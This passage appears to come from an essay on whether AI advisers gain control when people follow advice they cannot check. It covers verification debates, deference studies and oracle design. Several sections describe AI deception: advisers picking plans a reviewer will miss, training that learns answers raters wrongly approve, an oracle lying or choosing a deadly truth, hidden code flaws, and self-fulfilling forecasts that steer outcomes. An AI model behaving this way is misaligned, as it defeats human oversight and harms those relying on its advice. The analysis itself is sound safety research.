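Problems like this belong to a class called NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. "Quickly" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Doubling the number of exams might multiply the time by four or eight. But if a computer had to try every timetable, doubling the number of exams would square the number of timetables to try. Most computer scientists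 believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the comparison between P and NP proves much less than people think. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The comparison therefore shows only that, among problems whose solutions are easy to check, checking a solution is easier than producing one. It doesn't show whether the same is true of other problems.

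Wentworth also gave an example in which producing is easier than checking. Writing a computer program that halts is trivial, since it only has to print a word and stop. Checking whether somebody else's program will halt or run forever can be extremely hard. If the program tests one number after another until it finds an exception to an unproved mathematical conjecture, nobody can say whether it halts without settling the conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that no general method gives the right answer for every program.

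Christiano replied that the same thing happens with a pile of sand. If someone asks him for a pile more than six inches tall, he can make one of twelve inches, but judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". He didn't think this made it hard to check whether someone had made a tall pile, because he could ask for a taller one. Likewise, anyone who asks for a program that halts can reject one they can't understand.

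This is a good reply to the halting example, because it shows that the person who asks for advice can also decide what kind of answer to accept. A minister doesn't need a method for judging every possible plan if she can insist on one that she understands. But sending a plan back only helps if there is another that she can understand. Point 30 in effect claims that people can't check any plan powerful enough to be decisive, and neither the sand example nor the halting example shows whether that is true.

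For the argument about authority, whether checking a recommendation is easier than producing it matters less than whether people can check it with the time and staff they have. Suppose a plan would take people 10,000 years of expert work to produce and 1% of that to check. Checking it would still take a hundred years of expert work, and the minister may have a team of five and a week to decide. A program that prints one word, by contrast, might take one minute to write and two minutes to check, so checking is the harder task, but any programmer can do it.

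A similar point came up when Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He suspected that a stronger belief lay behind Christiano's view, that checking is generally easy, and he thought it was badly wrong. A commenter who shared Christiano's view replied that he was defending only the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing. That claim may be all Christiano needs for his purposes, but it isn't enough to refute the first step of the argument about authority. Refuting that step requires showing that checking is easy enough for the people who make the decision.

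Wentworth thought that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his refrigerator or his carpet, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. An earlier post, *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. It takes in air from the room and blows the hot part of it out of the window through a single hose. Other air must replace what leaves, and on a hot day much of it will be warm air from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine but may never notice the warm air coming in under the door.

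Christiano and Wentworth have debated how bad this design is. Disagreement between two careful people about a household appliance is some evidence for Wentworth's view, but it is limited because most of the buyers wanted a cooler room and got one. Another commenter on Wentworth's later post reported the opposite experience with popular products, usually discovering clever features that buyers hadn't appreciated.

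Some results are hard to interpret even when everyone can see them. One comment under the same post describes a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once and fails if any part is faulty. The product fails, and the worker who made the backup yellow connector doesn't know whether he did his job properly. Finding out would be a large project. Similarly, when an economic policy fails, people may not be able to tell whether any one piece of advice behind it was good.

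The same commenter imagined receiving a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator best served his long-term values. He couldn't use the proof because he didn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it described them correctly. More computing power wouldn't help, and the distinction between P and NP doesn't apply, because nobody has defined what would count as a solution. National policies often have this problem. Two ministers could agree on every forecast for a tariff cut and still disagree about whether cheaper food is worth the closure of a steelworks.

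### Advisers that search for convincing answers

Everything so far could apply to an adviser that makes honest mistakes. Checking becomes much harder if the adviser chooses its answers based on whether people will accept them.

Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad plans and approves all the good ones. One adviser makes random errors in 10% of its plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are bad and the reviewer misses ten, so about 1% of the plans she approves are bad. A second adviser drafts 50 bad plans, works out which ones she would miss, and submits one of those. If each draft independently has a one in ten chance of getting past her, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but her 90% success rate applies to random mistakes, not to mistakes chosen because she would miss them.

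An AI could behave like the second adviser without wishing or planning to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky says in his list for MIRI that people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable errors. If developers train the AI to get high ratings, the training process will find some answers that people wrongly rate highly, and the AI will learn to give them.

Asking the adviser to be clearer can make this worse. In 2012 Yudkowsky imagined users who grow tired of taking an oracle's answers on faith and require that its plans be understandable. The oracle now has to choose its explanation partly for its effect on the reader. If its goal is a good outcome, it might tell the user something false to get her to do what produces that outcome. An oracle whose goal is an accurate explanation can also cause harm. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to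 get rid of a disease. The oracle predicts that learning the disease will soon be fatal would drive the patient to suicide, which would end the disease at no cost, so it truthfully reports that the patient will soon die of it.

An adversary's advice is harder to check the more work the adversary puts into it. After *AGI Ruin* appeared, another researcher asked Yudkowsky to imagine that a copy of himself had written an honest textbook on making AI safe, and that an evil copy had spent just as long on a deceptive one. If he were given one of the two, how long would he need to become 90% confident about which it was? Yudkowsky replied that it depends on what the evil copy wants. If it wanted him to adopt a design that handed it the universe, he might see through a book that took 200 years of work, but not one that took 200,000. If it only wanted him to make some lethal mistake, he didn't think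 he could reach 90% at all, or at least not without spending as long as the evil copy had. Against that kind of adversary, checking advice is not much easier than producing it.

Wentworth raised the same objection to the pile of sand example. He argued that an adviser that wants to fool someone will look for a pile that seems to be twelve inches tall, rather than hand over one of 6.0000001 inches and wait for a complaint. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either.

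Christiano and Wentworth disagreed most sharply about software. Verifying that a large program has no security flaw is much harder than hiding one in it, because the attacker can concentrate on a single spot while the defender has to search everywhere. Christiano accepted this, but observed that other people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody points it out. He had looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that even laypeople could soon recognise the trick once someone had explained it. A second AI might therefore point out flaws for people to confirm. Wentworth thought the contest entries were weak evidence, because people would fail to notice the flaws that remain hard to recognise even after an explanation. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and settling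 disputed cases by attacking the software.

Christiano makes the stronger case on method in this exchange, because his proposal would produce evidence, while Wentworth mostly explains why evidence is scarce. However, people can confirm that a flaw exists without being able to confirm that none remain. A company that fixes every reported flaw still doesn't know whether the next version is safe to install. Wentworth thinks a single property that people can't verify is enough to cause serious trouble if their survival depends on it.

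### Which recommendations the first step covers

The first step of the argument holds when the people deciding can neither follow the reasoning behind a recommendation nor forecast its result in the time they have, and the actual result would come too late to correct a mistake or be too hard to interpret. They can then check only the source. This is true of many national economic policies, and of any plan that people can carry out only once and that depends on facts only the AI has discovered. It is also usually true of a large computer program that must contain no hidden flaw, unless the program is written so that people can prove it has none.

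The first step does not cover the exam timetable, or a mathematical proof that a reader or a proof-checking program can go through step by step. It covers a protein design if a doctor would inject the protein on the strength of the design alone, but not if a laboratory will test the protein first and the only decision is whether to run the test. Most players can't check a computer's chess move before playing it, but the first step is limited to important matters, and a bad move rarely does more harm than losing the game.

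Whether a recommendation can be checked also depends on who is available to check it and how the adviser chose it. A dose that nobody on the ward can check at four in the morning can be checked when the pharmacist arrives at eight. A reviewer may be able to judge a plan from an adviser who makes random errors, but not the same plan from an adviser who chose it to get past her. She may not notice the difference, because a plan chosen this way will look like one she has checked successfully.

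## Whether people follow advice they cannot check

The second step of the argument is that people follow AI recommendations they cannot check. If they refused all such recommendations, an AI adviser would control nothing, even if it were far beyond human understanding.

To test whether people follow advice they can't check, researchers plant wrong recommendations and measure how often people accept them. Approval rates alone are poor evidence, because people may approve a recommendation after studying it or without reading it. Researchers can plant a wrong answer only if they know the right one, so they can't run this experiment on advice that nobody can check. The best substitute is advice that the researchers can check but the participants can't, or can check only with effort.

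### Doctors with a bad adviser

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

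| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were good, but when they were bad, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. This matters for step 2 because it suggests that people defer more when they are less able to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern elsewhere, with users more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to corroborate. However, users would probably soon lose confidence in a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

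Language models can also give reasons for their suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, and the others about 85%. The training evidently didn't protect them, but the gap would probably have been much larger if they had fully accepted all three errors.

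A citation can make a wrong answer far more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's answer. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians who had been right on their own saw a wrong answer from the model, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one.

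The physicians judged whether a cited source supported the answer, so many of those who gave in had checked the answer and been misled by that check, rather than rubber-stamping it. However, the comparison was not randomised, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

### A reasoning test with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave members of the general public seven puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

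In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those who worked alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

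In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
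| Second, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 57.7% |

These percentages leave out cases in which people didn't ask the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they adopted the wrong answer on roughly 42% of all such puzzles. In the second experiment, about a third of the participants used the chatbot once or not at all.

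Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer uncritically. They distinguish this from using a calculator for one part of a problem while still thinking about the rest. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, and people who did better on a short intelligence test surrendered less.

The experiments show that people often fail to check what they could, since anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers. People might defer even more to advice they can't check. Those who rejected a wrong answer in these experiments usually had the right one, which means that they had solved the puzzle themselves, and a person who receives a plan she can't understand can't do that. But the most anyone could lose in these experiments was 20 cents and a lottery entry. Someone who knows that she can't judge a plan, and has a great deal to lose, might refuse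 it for that reason.

### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million everyday conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They classified the conversations with a program that protects users' privacy. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

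Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some cases, users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it "you know better than me", on matters that included money and physical safety. Others asked what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They appeared to send the messages word for word. A few came back with regrets, including the recurring complaint "it wasn't me".

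People may defer often despite the low rate, because Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only when it distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A man who asks Claude which pension to choose, doesn't understand the answer and follows it anyway may not be counted, especially if the pension is a good one. The researchers also couldn't see most of what users did after a conversation ended.

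Their findings on users' ratings may be more relevant to step 2. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than the average conversation. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, the share with such a risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the users or the models had changed. If people like handing over their decisions, an AI company that trains its models on users' approval has little reason to discourage it. But most people can judge a text message to a boyfriend, so these users, like Shaw and Nave's participants, mostly could have checked the advice but chose not to.

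### Professionals who overrule the machine

Good evidence also shows that people sometimes reject AI advice, and some of it predates the spread of chatbots. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores the risk to the child to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

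This study is more persuasive than a puzzle about a ball because it involves a real workplace and real children. But the hotline staff had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence about the child and could tell that some scores didn't fit. The study shows that people can resist advice they can partly check, but step 2 is about advice they can't check at all.

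Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions about chest X-rays too little weight compared with their own readings. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The radiologists also treated the two readings as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist with an AI.

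Trials with language models have produced similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. If the doctors who could use the model had simply copied its answers, they should have gained most of those 16 points, but they gained only two. Some may have asked it poor questions, but they plainly did not accept its answers automatically.

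More recent work hasn't overturned this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians see language models, concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. The 46 physicians who often gave in to wrong answers with a citation also tended to reject correct answers without one. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right but had no supporting citation, they switched only 34% of the time.

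Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

That last result is some evidence against step 2. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score exactly as well as the AI. If a person working with an AI that outperforms them does worse than the AI alone, the person must have rejected some good advice. So the AI in these experiments did not have the kind of control a delegate would have.

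This may change, because the same evidence gives employers a reason to discourage people from overruling the AI. A hospital manager who reads that doctors worsen a good AI's results could reasonably ask them, for the patients' benefit, to stop interfering. If she still requires their signatures on the form, she will have created the arrangement the argument describes, in which doctors sign off on decisions the AI makes.

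The studies also differ in what people could use to judge the advice. Hotline staff who had a family's records resisted bad scores, while radiologists with little experience mostly accepted bad suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* fits this pattern, since a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. So step 2 is most plausible for people who have no independent view of the matter, and these are the people step 1 describes. The experiments can't show how many of them would refuse to decide at all.

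### Choosing between advisers when some are lying

A person with several advisers can compare them, even if each one knows far more than she does. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried this with chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. *Deception Chess* is the organiser's account of the first game.

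The weak player, Alex, was rated roughly 700 points below his advisers, so they should score about 98% against him. The organiser estimated that the computer was about 400 points stronger than Alex, who should therefore have scored about 9% against it without help. With the advisers' help, he won. He concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and he avoided risky positions even when the advisers recommended them. He thought that every move he made came from at least one adviser. He found it much easier to judge which suggestion was best than to think of a good move himself.

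Alex was less good at judging people. After the game he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given good advice for most of the game to gain his trust, planning to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. The same liar also talked Alex out of a strong-looking queen move by making up a risk that the queen would get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the risk was real, so the lie had saved him from a serious mistake.

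The second game had stronger advisers than the first, and the player was a near-beginner. He was short of time and followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, though the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. He lost soon afterwards. After the game, he correctly identified both liars.

The organiser completed only these two games, which are too few to estimate reliably how often deceptive advisers succeed, and nobody played the same opponents without advice for comparison. The second player also struggled with chess notation. The games do show that picking a good move and picking an honest adviser are different skills, since the winner chose good moves without identifying the honest adviser and the loser did the reverse. The participants also noticed that the beginner's advisers could hardly discuss specific sequences of moves with him, so they had to appeal to general principles,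 where the liars could sound as sensible as the honest adviser.

### Blame, haste, competition and lost skill

People may also defer when they are neither lazy nor gullible. Suppose a doctor thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p. If she follows it and it is wrong, she will receive an amount of blame F. If she overrules it and it was right, she will receive an amount O. Following it costs her p × F on average, and overruling it costs her (1 − p) × O. Overruling is the safer choice for her only if

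p > O / (O + F).

If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overruling it bring equal blame, a doctor who wants to limit her blame should overrule it whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, she should do so only when she is more than 80% sure the advice is wrong. A doctor who is 70% sure that the advice will hurt her patient then protects herself by following it. As the AI's reputation improves, the blame for wrongly overruling it probably grows, because a jury or a head of department will find it harder to understand why she ignored it. Such pressure isn't always decisive, since staff at the Allegheny hotline overruled wrong scores even when they had to ask permission.

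Lack of time seems to have a less direct effect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not clearly make those who consulted the chatbot more likely to adopt a wrong answer, although an analysis of all three experiments together did find more surrender under time pressure. Haste may matter mainly because it leaves people without an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. AI advice doesn't necessarily save time. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer over them. If a clinic bought such a system to shorten appointments, its doctors might make up the time by reading the advice less carefully.

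Competition also encourages people to check less. Two law firms might use the same AI to draft contracts, with a partner spending three hours reading each draft at one firm and ten minutes at the other. If nearly all the drafts are good, the second firm can charge much less, and clients may not discover the difference for years. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this sort of pressure to remove the human from the decision, but it can also leave the human in place and cut the time spent reading. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that teams of people and AIs could outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects their human members' values. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither includes a measurement of how much checking has declined.

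Loss of skill is better documented. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

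If the AI did cause the decline, following advice can make later advice harder to check. A doctor who could once have noticed a growth that the AI missed may no longer notice it. Step 1 would then become true of her because step 2 had been true for some months. Not every lost skill matters in this way. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't regard it as a loss of empowerment when someone who has satellite navigation forgets how to navigate by the stars. The colonoscopy case is more worrying because a doctor needs the lost skill to catch the AI's mistakes.

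### Presidents and cabinets

Governments have begun to give AI advisers official positions. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers made them and give technical advice. The announcement came six months before the system was due to start, so it can't show how often ministers change their minds because of the system's advice.

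More is known about one informal case, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) describes, quoting a report in TIME. At a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, US President Donald Trump spent hours asking questions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

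Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked the question. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Grok gave a forecast, which Trump could have compared with the views of his intelligence agencies, but the report does not show whether he did. The episode is better evidence of how trust can grow than of whether people follow advice they cannot check, since a single forecast that came true seems to have impressed him a good deal.

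In October 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. Their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) is partisan, but it cites press reports of two military cases. In one, US forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials discovered only just in time that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. In the other, a strike on an Iranian school killed at least 123 children, and a press report partly blamed overreliance on AI. Neither case has been shown to involve Grok. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

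Officials can also depend on AI without asking it what to do. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area. Like the welfare officer with the ranked list, a minister who reads the summary may never learn what it leaves out. Counting how often officials overrule AI recommendations would not show this.

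A South Korean journalist asked how anyone could tell whether a president who uses AI is still in charge or is merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, replied in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". Bryson thinks that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is that other people and institutions can hold that power to account. This relies on courts, legislatures and officials rather than on the president's own habits, and they could object only if they knew that the president had consulted an AI.

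The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same risk in medicine, where a diagnosis the doctor typed in can reappear in the model's answer as if it were an independent conclusion.

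A president in this position might follow every recommendation and still be the one who decides, like officials who tune a system until it ranks bids the way they want. The questions he typed would show whether the idea was originally his, which is a good reason to keep a record of them.

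## Whether being followed is the same as being in control

A homeowner who turns on the heating whenever the hall thermometer shows less than 18 degrees follows the thermometer without questioning it. If the reading is off by three degrees, the house will be three degrees too warm or too cold. But the thermometer doesn't control the temperature of the house in the way a person would, because it has no goal of its own and the homeowner chose 18 degrees as the target.

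This is a problem for the equivalence claim, the third step of the argument, because it shows that an outcome can depend entirely on something that controls nothing. A man who settles every decision by tossing a coin has stopped making decisions himself, but the coin isn't making them either. If an AI adviser were like the coin or the thermometer, people who followed it blindly would lose control without giving it to the AI.

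### An adviser with no aims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adviser of this kind, called Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then uses the theories to calculate the probability of each answer to a question, such as whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

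The team argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one state of the world to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no preference between them unless its designers give one more weight. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could only output probabilities and would have no goals. To keep it that way, developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after people read its answers.

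After the team posted a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, one reader objected that if people "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent". A defender of the design answered that whether a system is an agent depends on how people train it, not on what they later do with its output. Someone else suggested that the AI might not be an agent by itself but might be one when combined with the way people use it.

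A later reply in the same discussion offers a test that helps settle this. An agent selects its outputs to bring about a certain outcome, so it must change them if people respond differently. Suppose a mayor always does the opposite of what her AI adviser recommends. An AI that aims to get an unsafe bridge closed, and knows her habit, will advise her to keep it open. An AI that only estimates the chance of a collapse will give her the same figure whatever she does with it. That estimate affects what happens to the bridge, but the AI didn't choose it to bring about a particular outcome.

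The test works less well when people ask for plans. Raymond D, who criticized the design in that discussion, pointed out that anyone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. If somebody always plays the highest-rated move, the classifier and the user together play like a strong chess program. In the same way, a minister could ask a predictor how likely unemployment is to fall under each of 10,000 policies and adopt the one with the highest probability. The predictor has no preference for low unemployment, but together they pursue it as single-mindedly as an agent would. The chosen policy might even work by driving the unemployed out of the country. The minister chose the aim, as the owner of the house chose 18 degrees, but she didn't choose the means and may not understand them. Bengio and his co-authors accept that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking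 what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it.

Yudkowsky had doubted much earlier that a powerful question-answerer could lack goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that an oracle has to pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones, and decide what to find out and how to think about it. He regarded this as powerfully pursuing a goal, even if the goal is only to answer questions. One commenter added that an oracle's advice is an obvious actuator, the part of a machine that moves things.

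The defence of Scientist AI on LessWrong described a spectrum of training methods rather than a sharp line between agents and everything else. At one end, developers reward a system for a company's share price over many years, which would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. At the other end, they score each output directly and ignore its effects, which makes an agent much less likely, though not impossible. Raymond D agreed that the design moves away from agency but expected its safeguards to break down in an AI with superhuman abilities. Both sides seem to accept the spectrum but disagree about how far a very capable system can drift along it by accident.

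Much of the equivalence claim would hold even if Bengio's design succeeded completely, because the claim compares an AI that advises with the same AI acting as a delegate. A thermometer wired to a boiler would still have no target temperature. If a system without aims can't control anything as an adviser, it can't do so as a delegate either, so the two roles are still equivalent. People who follow such a system blindly should worry more about its mistakes than about its power.

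### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction would come true. Requiring the oracle to be accurate therefore doesn't determine which prediction it gives.

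Suppose a regulator publishes an AI's estimate of the chance that a bank will have a run this month, and savers trust these estimates completely. If the published estimate is 5%, nearly everyone leaves their money in the bank, and the true chance of a run is 5%. If it is 99%, people rush to withdraw, and the true chance is 99%. An estimate of 50% would also start a rush, so it would be too low. The AI therefore has two honest and accurate forecasts to choose from, and its choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

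An AI whose only goal is accuracy may still favor one of the two forecasts. If an event has probability *p* and the AI announces *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. An AI that picks the forecast with the smallest expected error will therefore announce 99% and cause the run. Rubi and Johannes fear the same thing on a larger scale, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

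An official who later compared these forecasts with events would find nothing wrong, because each forecast came true. She also couldn't tell whether the AI had a systematic preference or had given the first consistent answer it found. In the latter case, the AI would decide the bank's fate without steering it, like the coin. Self-fulfilling predictions are the clearest case of an honest predictor that can steer, but the LessWrong reply that proposed the test for agents set them aside in a footnote.

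Bengio's team discussed this problem in 2025 and suggested asking the AI about an imaginary world in which its answer disappears before anyone reads it. The forecast for the bank then has only one correct value. Another copy of the AI can judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. But the AI's data may rule out the imaginary world, in which case the laws of probability allow any answer. Rubi and Johannes describe another difficulty. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask such an oracle about the price of semiconductors, each oracle ignores the influence of its own forecast but not its rival's, and the two can end up agreeing on a self-fulfilling forecast. Raymond D added that several descriptions of the world might fit all the data but give different answers to the questions people care about. People couldn't monitor how a superintelligent AI chose among them.

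*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a different solution. The predictor predicts what would happen after each possible announcement, but its training still never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Ordinary program code around the predictor then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The code can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

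For the bank, a criterion might be to publish whichever accurate forecast leads to fewer runs. Whoever sets the criterion then chooses between saving the bank and ruining it, which is better than leaving that choice to the AI. It also means that a regulator who publishes the 5% forecast is making policy, even if the public believes the regulator is only reporting a fact.

The 2026 paper includes a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance would be no more than one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that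 training never rewards, but they have not measured either one. The guarantee also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that people build around the predictor, as a minister does by asking it for the best plan and carrying that plan out unread.

In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio went further and said he believed the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, the safety comes from how developers train the predictor, and restricting it to advice adds little.

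### Following advice without taking it at face value

Many advisers have aims, and the people they advise often know it. A minister who suspects that her adviser always wants bigger budgets can allow for this when she reads its recommendations. She may then follow every one in her own way and still not do what the adviser wants.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a listener knows that an adviser has different aims, the adviser can credibly report only a rough range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such an arrangement exists, but the theorem still holds.

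Suppose the minister has to set a budget for flood defences on a scale from 0 to 1. The right budget is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the AI knows what it is. The minister wants to get as close to it as possible, while the AI aims for 0.1 above it. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the budget she chooses and the one they were aiming for.

She can't rely on exact figures from the AI, because it would always inflate them by more than she corrected for. If she believed every figure, it would add 0.1 to the truth. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for that, it would add 0.2.

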